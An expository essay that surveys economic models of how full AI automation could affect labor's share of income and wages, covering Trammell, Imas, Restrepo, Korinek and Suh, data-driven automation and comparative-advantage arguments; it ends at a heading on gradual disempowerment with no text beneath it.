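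In Jones and Tonetti's model, people end up with all the income only if growth has nearly stopped. Trammell's version weakens that link, because the stock of machines can keep growing by 30 percent a year while the labor share approaches 100 percent. Official statistics might still show almost no growth in consumption, since statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If 99 percent of consumer spending goes to human services whose quantity is fixed, a 30 percent rise in machine goods adds only 0.3 percent to real consumption. Such an economy could still have an enormous capacity to build power stations or warships.

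### Economists who expect the demand to last

The economist Alex Imas gives a less abstract version of the argument. Google DeepMind recently made him its director of artificial general intelligence (AGI) economics, according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026). In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas predicts that spending and jobs will move into a "relational sector," where the person is part of what the customer buys. He includes artists, craftspeople, teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff, and counts nearly 50 million Americans who already work in fields like these. His claim is more modest than the result of Trammell's model. He accepts that the labor share may well fall but expects it to remain substantial.

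Imas relies mainly on how spending changes as people get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today, because people can eat only so much. He cites work by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. If that pattern holds, relational services could take a larger share of spending even without the cost disease. The highest-earning fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the lowest-earning fifth, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

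In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Adam Ozimek points to jobs that people still do even though machines could have taken them over long ago. The player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters, and government forecasters expect their number to fall by only 1 percent over a decade. The most expensive restaurants use the fewest tablets and the most staff.

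The waiters are weak evidence, since a tablet can't carry plates. The musicians are a better test, but they also show the limits of the argument. A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times. Musicians are therefore a much smaller share of the population than before recorded music became common, even though Americans are far richer. Ozimek himself notes that cinemas stopped hiring musicians when sound films arrived, and that most people buy factory-made furniture. If AI leaves too little demand for human work, he would add a wage subsidy.

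### What buyers pay for a person

People say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when it was labeled as made by AI. It is less clear whether they will pay more for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was by an AI rated it lower, but they would pay just as much money, and do just as much work, to read the rest. This was true even among the 36 percent of people who said they valued human writing more.

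*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tests the same question in a small market. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. Other games came from an AI that wrote its own instructions and could not test the result. Buyers named the highest price, up to a dollar, that they would pay to play a finished game instead of the plain one it started from. A random draw set the actual price, so buyers had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

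In the first of the three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of human amateurs. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of the professionals. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's advantage, which across the studies was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. Without labels, buyers could not tell the games apart, and gave the AI's games a 59 percent chance of having a human designer and the human games 58 percent.

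This is good evidence that a "made by humans" label adds little to a cheap digital product by a stranger. But an AI wrote the code for every game, so even the games designed by humans were partly machine-made, and no buyer met a designer. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between buyer and producer might matter more than a label, and that their result may not carry over to markets dominated by stars, such as music. Their result is even less informative about nursing.

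Imas's experiments give a more favorable result. He and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product if they learned that other people, chosen at random, could not buy it. He and Graelin Mandel then auctioned art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent, apparently because people assume that a machine can always make another. Imas concludes that people's desire for exclusivity never runs out and that human work can satisfy it. But the experiment measured how much value exclusivity adds, and the premium for AI-generated prints was still about half as large as the premium for human-made ones.

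Some of the preference for human work may be a reaction to AI. In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it beside art labeled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Buyers also need to know who made a product. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points out that they increasingly cannot tell from the product itself, so a lasting premium for human work may require someone to verify who made it.

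Services in which customer and provider meet do not have this problem, but there is little evidence on what people would pay for them. *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a survey by Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell that covered attitudes but not prices. Prospective patients rated therapy far lower if the therapist used AI to help with communication, even if the therapist told them about it.

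Customers sometimes pay extra to avoid a person. A 2025 report by Obi, summarized by Automotive World, found that a ride in a driverless Waymo taxi cost 31 percent more than an Uber on average, and that 70 percent of people who had tried Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft. People who dislike the idea of a driverless car probably never tried one, so the 70 percent figure overstates how much the general public likes them. *Human or Robot?* (2025) cites research in which shoppers preferred a robot when buying something embarrassing. In the same research, customers of luxury services were less keen on robots than other customers, apparently because they wanted to feel superior to whoever served them and could not feel that way about a robot.

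Trammell's model requires only that some taste for human provision survive when machine goods become plentiful, because the relative price of human work then rises by itself. A small premium for human work in an experiment today is therefore compatible with a very high labor share later, but a premium of zero is not, and the experiments with stories and games found roughly zero.

### Other scarce goods and contests

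Other things besides human work would also stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artifacts, clear flight paths for private jets, and anything that a patent holder chose to sell in small quantities. People might spend their money on these instead of on human work. Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent, so human performance does not start with an advantage over natural resources.

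Adding such goods to his model reduces labor's share but does not eliminate it. If beaches are exactly as scarce and desirable as human services, labor receives about 50 percent of spending when K is 10, instead of 99 percent. With nine such goods, labor receives 10 percent. The objection weakens the model, perhaps greatly, but would defeat it only if new scarce goods kept appearing forever.

Other goods stay valuable because people want to have more of them than their rivals do. Trammell calls these contest goods, and his examples include weapons, legal services, cybersecurity and marketing. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use 10 AI lawyers, and later each use 20. A company now needs two extra lawyers to gain the advantage that one extra lawyer used to give. Each AI lawyer is worth half as much, but there are twice as many, so total spending on them stays the same. Constant spending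 on contests of this kind keeps labor's share below 100 percent but does not push it toward zero.

Some contests work differently. If the evidence settles a case once both sides have competent lawyers, more lawyers add nothing and spending on them dwindles. In war, by contrast, underdogs sometimes win through luck, but luck may matter less as armies grow, until the larger army almost always wins. An additional robot soldier could then stay just as valuable no matter how many each side had, and military spending could outgrow wages without limit. The model would fail in such an arms race unless the rivals agreed to stop it.

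### Wants that never run out

Ordinary goods can plausibly raise well-being only up to a ceiling. A household with warehouses full of cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than any chef, would probably prefer a concert ticket to more of these goods. But some wants may have no ceiling. Trammell gives the example of a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and can turn machines into happy artificial minds. One more machine is always worth at least some fixed amount to her, however many already exist.

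Labor's share of income can fall sharply even if each extra machine adds only a tiny amount of well-being. If everyone shared her values and each extra machine was always worth at least 0.01 units of well-being, the labor share in Trammell's model would be 79 percent when K is 10, 27 percent when K is 100 and under 4 percent when K is 1,000. Trammell argues that even one person with these values could eventually drive labor's share to zero. Other people have less use for additional machines, so she saves more than they do and buys machines from them, which keeps the price of machines high. People who want to live much longer, or to fund the invention of new pleasures, might have the same effect.

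Imas expects rich people to compete for status by buying exclusive human services, since only a few can have them. But they can also compete through what they own, and Trammell observes that people already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses or newspapers. In the purest version, they compete to be the richest person in the world. Someone who spends a fortune on servants has less to invest than a rival who puts it all into machines, so over time more of the world's wealth belongs to people who compete by investing. In principle, two such rivals could drive the capital share to 100 percent.

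If these arguments hold, even for very few people, the model fails. But they depend on great fortunes continuing to grow for a very long time without high taxes, spendthrift heirs or confiscation, so they are more convincing about the distant future than about the first decades after full automation.

### The time that human services take

Trammell's original formula treats machine goods and human services as separate pleasures that never get in each other's way. In reality, a customer has to spend time on most of them. He therefore considers a second formula:

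u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is the fraction of time people spend on human services, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Time with a person is worth 1, and the same time spent on machine goods is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If N is 2 and machine goods are plentiful, customers give up twice as much enjoyment as a human service provides, so they would refuse it even if it were free.

People already spend far more in total on films than on live theater, although a theater seat often costs more. Trammell thinks rich customers who prefer Waymo would not go back to Uber even if Uber were free, just as few people would commute on a free horse. The same argument applies to appetite and to space at home, because a meal cooked by a person takes the place of one that might taste better, and handmade furniture takes up room that could go to something more comfortable.

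If the argument holds, human wages might fall to zero along with labor's share of income. Trammell thinks that otherwise wages could well rise after full automation, even as labor's share falls, because people would still gain from specializing in what they do relatively best.

The formula gives such a stark answer partly because it assumes that every hour of machine entertainment is as good as the last. If people tire of it, they will leave some time for each other. An hour of a customer's time can also take much more than an hour of human work to fill. A songwriter may spend years on a four-minute song, and a luxury hotel can employ several people for each guest. People also buy some services because a person provides them. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that taxi rides are a poor comparison, because in many kinds of relational work a robot would provide a different service rather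 than a worse version of the same one.

The time argument therefore refutes the model for services such as driving, where it matters little that a person does the work. The argument is weaker for psychotherapy, religious ministry or coaching children's football, unless people come to prefer the company of machines. It could also fail if buyers were satisfied by a trivial human contribution that took none of their time, such as one hand-sewn stitch in a machine-made sweater, though Trammell doubts that many would pay much for the stitch.

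### New products and the historical record

The argument about luxuries has been partly tested. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) calculated how much labor goes into American goods and services, including their supply chains, and compared this with what households buy. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive products. A 2018 draft put the difference between households near the top and bottom of the income range at 6 to 8 percentage points. This preference should have raised the labor share as the country grew richer.

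It did, but cheaper machines pulled the labor share down at the same time. The draft separates the effects, in percentage points:

| Effect on the US labor share | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer households buying more labor-intensive products | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Firms replacing labor with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switching to products that machines made cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
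| Total in Hubmer's model | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 |

Until the early 1980s, the replacement of labor and the effect of higher incomes roughly canceled out. After that, equipment prices fell faster, and the replacement of labor had the larger effect.

These results support Trammell's model less than they first seem to, because a product can be labor-intensive without being human-intrinsic. Families who paid for college in those years paid mostly for teaching that no machine could provide, and they might have chosen an AI tutor that taught as well as a professor. In Hubmer's data, rich people buy more of what machines cannot make, but they might do so even if they don't care whether a human provides it.

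Trammell draws the broader lesson from the study that people kept finding new uses for capital. His model leaves this out because it treats all machine goods as alike. If Coke and 7Up were the only sodas, a glut of 7Up would eventually make Coke expensive and increase its share of soda spending. In fact, original Coke's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though Americans drink many times more soda than they did a century ago and the Coca-Cola Company, unlike the world's workers, can restrict its output to keep the price up. Other companies had a strong incentive to invent alternatives, and some of Coke's customers liked them.

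He applies the same reasoning to Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but that a song would always need a singer, so nearly all spending would one day go to songs. A thousand years later, almost no spending goes to songs, because people invented things like cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace.

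Songs are a narrow category, and a Mongolian who had bet on human services in general would have done much better. Trammell agrees that haircuts, nursing and teaching are the main exception to his pattern. But he thinks they succeeded because nothing else could match human minds and hands, an advantage that full automation would remove. Few workers in the past have had nothing to sell except being human. Live musicians and makers of handmade goods come closest, and they have kept their customers but have not come to dominate the economy.

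New products can be added to the model by letting N stand for the most that existing machine goods could contribute to well-being:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N never changes, this behaves like Trammell's original formula. If inventions raise N as fast as the supply of machine goods grows, the result reverses, even before counting what the inventors earn:

| Machine goods (K) | Labor share if N stays at 10 | Labor share if N grows in step with K |
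|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

N does not have to grow quite that fast, because machines that do the inventing also earn income for their owners. Labor's share depends on how much each doubling of the machine stock adds to well-being once some machines work on new products. If each doubling adds more than the one before, labor's share falls to zero. If each adds the same amount, labor's share stays constant. If each adds less, Trammell's original argument still holds and labor's share eventually rises, though much later.

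This is the most damaging of Trammell's objections because it removes the ceiling on which the original result depends, without assuming utilitarian billionaires or endless arms races. Nobody knows whether invention can continue at such a pace, but he thinks superintelligent machines could create an almost unlimited range of products. People would also invent new kinds of performance, but only within the limits of the human body and mind.

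Imas replies that he is asking a different question, about where spending and jobs go in rich countries as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. He thinks artisans lost out to factories because most households could not afford to choose handmade goods. Once ordinary goods cost almost nothing, he expects spending to shift back to human work, and he points to billionaires who buy handmade clothes, original art and food picked and cooked by hand.

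In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. Society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet it still spends close to nothing on human performers. The habits of today's billionaires show what people do with more money when the range of goods stays the same, but that range will change over several decades. Imas's evidence is more useful for the years just after AI makes familiar goods cheap, before many new ones arrive.

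Trammell allows that some human work may be irreplaceable. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs that would beat them, and invention may never produce a footballer they would rather watch than Lionel Messi. He expects preferences like these to slow the fall in labor's share of income but not reverse it, and a few stars might collect most of labor's remaining share.

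## The case that every bottleneck task is eventually automated

A preference for human workers protects human-intrinsic work such as professional football, but most bottleneck tasks are not of this kind. Someone who needs a house rewired or a power station repaired mainly wants the job done, and hires a person because nothing else can do it yet. Several economists argue that such tasks can delay the fall of the labor share, perhaps by decades, but can't prevent it. If a machine could do the task at some finite cost, however high, that cost will eventually be worth paying in a growing economy.

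### A ceiling on the price of care

Suppose machines now make all the goods in the goods-and-care economy, and its 100 workers only give care, one unit each. People still want goods and care in equal amounts. A machine can give care, but so inefficiently that one unit takes machine time that could have made 20 goods. While the machines can make no more than 100 goods, nobody uses them for care. As more machines push capacity past 100 goods, care becomes the bottleneck and its price rises, as Baumol would expect. The price stops rising at 20 goods per unit of care, because at that price machine owners earn as much from care as from goods.

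From that point on, the workers earn 20 goods each, or 2,000 in all, however rich the economy becomes:

| Goods the machines could make | Pairs produced | Workers' income, in goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 143 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 571 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4,857 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 47,714 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

Care takes 95 percent of spending in every row, so the cost disease is as severe as ever, but in the last row nearly all the money goes to the owners of machines. If machines were ten times worse at care, this would only be delayed. Workers would get 2 percent of income in the last row, and another tenfold increase in the number of machines would bring their share back to 0.2 percent.

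The workers are almost as well off as when they were the only carers and received nearly all the income. Their 20 goods buy 0.95 of a pair in every row, compared with one pair each before. If someone invented the caring machine in an economy that could already make a million goods, the labor share would fall from almost 100 percent to 0.2 percent, but workers' living standards would fall by only 5 percent.

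### Restrepo's general argument

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows that the same thing happens in a much wider class of economies. He makes two assumptions. AGI arrives, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and compute then keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts the necessary energy as part of compute. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

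L + Q/α

where L is the human labor and Q the compute that go into it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. In the example, α for care is 20.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, advancing science and keeping order. The economy could keep growing without supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without its price rising forever. Restrepo grants that the boundary will depend on what future people want.

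If a bottleneck task were never automated, the limited number of people would cap how much of it could be done, and the value of one more unit would rise without limit as the economy grew. But a machine could supply that unit for α units of compute, and the price of compute does not rise without limit. Eventually the extra unit would be worth more than the compute, and someone would automate the task. Supplementary work can stay human, because its value may never reach the cost of the compute.

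Once machines do all the bottleneck work, people and compute simply add up. The example economy produces (Q + 20 × 100)/21 pairs, where Q is the number of goods the machines could make, so each worker counts as 20 units of machine capacity. Restrepo proves that output takes this form in general. If all work is bottleneck work, then

Y = A·(Q + Σ CEUₛ·Hₛ)

Hₛ is the number of people with skill s. CEUₛ ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where they are hardest to replace. A is the output added by one more unit of compute, 1/21 of a pair in the example. Before automation, adding machines made each carer more valuable, but afterward a carer is worth the machine time she saves, however many machines there are.

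Each worker therefore earns A·CEUₛ. This wage stays above zero because compute always has another use, but it stops growing. Since total compute keeps growing, the labor share falls toward zero. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn even less than their compute equivalent, because at a higher wage a machine would replace them.

Output in this economy grows as fast as compute, or faster if AI also does the research. For example, if each doubling of the level of technology makes the next improvement eight times as hard to find, and compute grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent a year. No human task limits growth, but growth explodes only if compute does.

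### Whether workers gain

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up with higher wages than they would in a world without AI. If a representative group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing the old way, in a competitive economy they would already have done so. The care example fits this argument, since its workers could afford 50 pairs before there were machines and can afford 95 now.

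But they could afford 100 when machines made the goods and only people gave care. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply published with Restrepo's chapter, makes this objection. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers would start from partial automation and could lose from further automation. His proof also requires that compute and labor be the only scarce inputs. If the AI economy outbids people in the AI-free zone for land or minerals, they may not be able to go on as before. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy as well.

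How automation affects workers' wages along the way depends on what limits it. If the software exists but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and wages in each occupation change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, a breakthrough can automate an occupation's last human task all at once. Workers in that occupation were highly paid because nothing else could do their work, and their pay suddenly drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

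### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's upper limit on labor's share of income is the compute equivalent of all people divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the world. He uses estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, which means eight billion people would perform about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹, so the limit is currently above 99.99 percent. Compute would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times for the limit to fall to one half, and roughly another hundred times for it to fall to 1 percent.

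Restrepo's figure for present computing capacity comes from an estimate for early 2023, and companies have installed a great many AI chips since then. By his figures, capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, computers would match all human brains between about 2050 and 2060. If capacity instead doubles every year from 2023, they would do so between about 2039 and 2046. Ten times as much capacity today would bring these dates forward by only three to five years.

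The choice of the brain as a yardstick matters more. The model depends on how much compute a machine needs to do a job, which may have little to do with how much a brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of adding two numbers, which takes a computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of billions. Better algorithms can also lower the requirement. According to Thompson and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If the compute needed to replace a person fell that far below the brain estimates, total compute would have to grow only 4- to 360-fold to reach the halfway point.

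Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, and they expect the chips that run AI to meet the same physical limits. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* estimates that transistors can still be packed about 140 times more densely. Most of the growth in Restrepo's calculation would therefore have to come from building more chips and from better software. Thompson and colleagues also cite research which found that, for tasks computer vision can already do, firms would have good reason to employ people for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's argument is about where the economy ends up, and these objections suggest that it could take a long time to get there.

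### Whether compute can replace the human touch

Restrepo's argument also requires that enough compute can replace a person in every kind of work, including work where people value human contact. He claims that a computer, though not human, can make up for the difference by being much better in other ways. An AI therapist might know its patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. If more compute can always make up for the lack of human contact, then the value people place on that contact only raises α, which delays automation without preventing it.

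This is convincing for medicine, since parents most want the child to recover. It is much less convincing for sport, because Thompson and colleagues point out that human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for, and it is hard to see how any amount of compute could supply them.

But they do not think this is enough by itself to preserve labor's share of income. Suppose nobody can automate football, but the most people will pay for it never exceeds some limit while the economy grows a thousandfold. Footballers keep their jobs, but their share of income shrinks to almost nothing. For labor to keep a large share, spending on irreplaceable human work has to keep up with total income.

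That happens in Trammell's model, because people lose interest in more machine goods. Restrepo rules it out by assuming constant returns to scale, so twice as much of everything is always worth exactly twice as much. Thompson and colleagues consider this one of his weakest assumptions. His formula covers what people enjoy as well as what firms produce, so it leaves no room for satiation, competition for status or changes in spending as people get richer. There is good evidence for the last of these. Lashkari co-wrote the study of rising incomes that Imas relies on. Thompson and colleagues add that people might want to do creative work for its own sake even when a machine could do it, though a job that people do for pleasure need not pay much.

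Trammell's list of wants that never run out is therefore also the best defense of Restrepo's result. If inventions keep giving people new reasons to want machines, the constant returns Restrepo assumes may be a fair approximation. Otherwise, his proof fails for work that people insist on having other people do, though it still applies to wiring, logistics and most other tasks that hold back growth today.

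### Wages can collapse before the last task is automated

In Restrepo's model, people lose their scarcity value when machines can do everything they do. Korinek and Suh show that this can happen sooner. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to do each task. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks.

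Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and a machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, there are 20 machines on each of those and only two workers on each of the others, so the output of the human tasks is scarce and wages are high. When machines can do 91 tasks, there are about 11 machines on each of them and about 11 workers on each of the nine human tasks. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine, so wages fall to what a machine earns, even though no machine can do the last nine tasks. The point at which this happens does not depend on σ, so wages fall this far even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

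With σ at 0.2, their formula gives the following path, where output per worker and wages both start at 1:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Four-fifths of the way through, automation seems to have been very good for workers in this economy. Wages then fall by 85 percent while machines take over another 9 percent of the tasks. Restrepo's guarantee still holds, since the last wage is no lower than the first, but that would be little comfort to people who had been earning nearly seven times as much.

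The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, which makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment is faster.

The outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. The brain is a finite computer, which suggests that it has one. In that case, machines eventually do everything, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain, and the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With σ at 0.5 and Korinek and Suh's other parameter values, wages and output rise together if machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages rise more slowly than output. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. The March 2024 draft puts the long-run labor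 share in the middle range at 100 percent, but its formulas imply zero, since wages in that range keep falling behind output.

They simulate four scenarios, all starting with a labor share of 66 percent:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks are added each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
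| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail stays human | Growth slows after the bout | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

In both AGI scenarios, wages end up about 64 percent below where they started. The bout of automation looks much like the aggressive scenario for several years, so it would be a mistake to judge the outcome too early. Wages recover after the bout only because people still do some tasks and investors eventually build enough machines to make those tasks scarce again.

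Korinek and Suh also consider two complications that have opposite effects on wages. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, investment eventually stalls. When a tenth of income goes to such inputs, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labor is no scarcer than capital. If machines also automate research, faster technical progress raises the value of everything, including labor, and wages can soar even as labor's share of income falls. They expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model, so the wage collapse in their AGI scenarios is better evidence about labor's share of income than about how well workers would live.

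### Jobs kept human by choice

A society could also decide to leave some work to people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, that people might reserve for humans even after machines could do them equally well. With enough of these jobs, labor would stay scarce and wages could grow after full automation became possible. Trammell's argument relies on individual customers' preferences, whereas a law or custom could protect a job even if many customers preferred the machine.

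Such rules may be hard to keep. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, defendants would have a strong case for being tried by a machine. With good enough robots, people might not be able to tell whether their priest was human.

The output lost by slowing automation also grows over time. Korinek and Suh calculate the policy that would make wages grow as fast as possible in their baseline AGI scenario. The government would leave automation unrestricted for the first 14 years, then limit it to 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything it could have produced. Voters would therefore have to give up more and more output to keep the policy, and any country that abandoned it would quickly outgrow the others.

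### High pay attracts machines

Even without such a gain for the whole economy, individual firms have good reason to automate bottleneck tasks. The more a task holds back output, the more the people who do it earn, and the more an employer saves by replacing them. This incentive leads to full automation in the case where Jones and Tonetti assume that machines can do every task, however unproductively.

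High wages also make it easier to recover the cost of developing a machine. Suppose an AI system costs $10 million to train for a task and saves $5 per hour of work, so that it pays for itself after 2 million hours. If wages rise until it saves $50 per hour, it pays for itself after 200,000 hours, a total that many more employers could reach. People therefore tend to keep doing tasks that few workers perform, or that are scattered across small firms, for longer than the difficulty of those tasks would suggest.

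In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues estimate these fixed costs for computer vision. They project that by 2035, 23 percent of American firms, which employ 60 percent of workers, will use the technology. The labor share first falls and then rises again, because AI becomes a poorer substitute for labor as automation proceeds. This shows how Baumol's mechanism can dominate for a while when a single technology runs out of tasks worth automating. It provides little evidence about a technology that can keep moving on to new tasks.

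In *Data-Driven Automation*, the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia explain why AI might keep moving on to new tasks. They assume that every unit of work produces data that can train a machine to do the same task. The machine's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is all the data so far and η is between zero and one, so more data always raises productivity, but by less and less.

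If automation stopped at some point, machines would keep improving at their own tasks, and with weak links the price of using a machine would fall toward zero relative to wages. People would keep doing the remaining tasks and producing data about them, so machines would also become ever more productive at those. Before long, a machine would be cheap and good enough to take over the next task. Automation therefore cannot stop, and the capital share rises to 100 percent. Baumol's effect raises human workers' pay along the way, but it also makes the economy put more effort into human tasks, which creates more of the data used to automate them.

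Wages rise at first and then level off, because the gain from working alongside better machines exactly offsets the loss from having fewer tasks. Automation can stop before every task is automated only if σ is greater than 1/η. When η is 0.2, σ would have to exceed 5, meaning that tasks substitute easily for one another, which is the opposite of weak links. If data from each task also helps machines with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, every task is eventually automated even when σ is greater than 1/η.

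However, the process can be extremely slow. If the number of machines is fixed, the fraction of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. When η is 0.2, total elapsed time must increase 16-fold for that fraction to halve. If people still did a tenth of all tasks after 20 years, they would do a twentieth after roughly 320 years. If investors can build more machines, growth explodes within a finite time, though wages still level off.

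The conclusion depends on the assumption that data improves machines without limit at every task. A robot may well learn from recordings of nurses how to lift a patient safely. But people won't buy tickets to watch a robot play football, even if it has learned from recordings of Messi, and much of the work in private homes leaves no usable record. How far such obstacles hold in practice depends on the particular task, so a general model can't settle it.

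### The reply from comparative advantage

Many economists answer predictions that machines will do everything with a standard argument about comparative advantage, which means giving up less of something else to do a task. Josh Hendrickson, for example, argues in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) that such predictions confuse being better at a task with having a comparative advantage in it.

In one example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, so she gives up 2 carrots for each banana. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so he gives up 4. Betty should grow bananas and Adam carrots. Then a new technology lets Adam grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He is now better than Betty at both, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so he should still trade carrots for her bananas. By the same reasoning, people will have work as long as they are relatively better at something. If AI improves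 at every task, wages fall relative to the price of compute until hiring people makes sense again.

All of this is correct, but labor's share of income can still be close to zero. Adam will never trade more than 4 carrots for a banana, because at a higher price he would grow his own. Betty's 5 bananas can therefore earn her at most 20 carrots. If there is one improved Adam, who grows 80 carrots, she earns at most a fifth of all income. But software can be copied, and with 100 Adams, who could grow 8,000 carrots, her share falls to a quarter of 1 percent. She still has a job, specializes in what she does relatively best and gains from trade. The workers in the care example are in the same position.

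Restrepo answers the same objection by pointing out that trade theory does not require both sides to specialize. When a large country trades with a very small one, the large country usually makes both products, and its costs set the price at which the small one can sell. People would be in the small country's position in an economy with abundant AI, so the cost of doing a task with AI would set the price people could charge for doing it.

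Hendrickson recognizes that comparative advantage would be worth little if wages fell to subsistence level. One of his two reasons to expect wages to stay above that level is that AI agents compete with each other for compute and drive up its price, which makes human labor cheap by comparison. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but a high price also encourages companies to build more. Korinek and Suh find that compute can earn exceptional returns for a time, perhaps a long time, and then becomes an ordinary investment once enough of it exists.

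His other reason is that people invent new tasks, and cheap labor gives them an incentive to invent ones that need workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage always raise the labor share. Such tasks have historically offset much of the effect of automation, though less so in the United States over the past three decades. Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would still have this effect after AGI, because they regard new jobs as new combinations of old abilities. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine with all the basic human abilities could do a new job as soon as someone thought of it.

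The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a narrower defense of human jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that comparative advantage will protect good jobs if something limits AI without also limiting people, such as a cap on the land and energy that data centers may use. Without such a limit, he thinks the greater danger is that AI takes the land and energy people live on, rather than their jobs. A reader of the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* described the extreme case, in which the resources that keep a worker alive would earn more if they were used to run AI. Betty can fall back on growing 10 carrots for herself only while she has a field, and the owners of 100 Adams could offer far more for it than she earns.

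## What gradual disempowerment accounts say about bottlenecks

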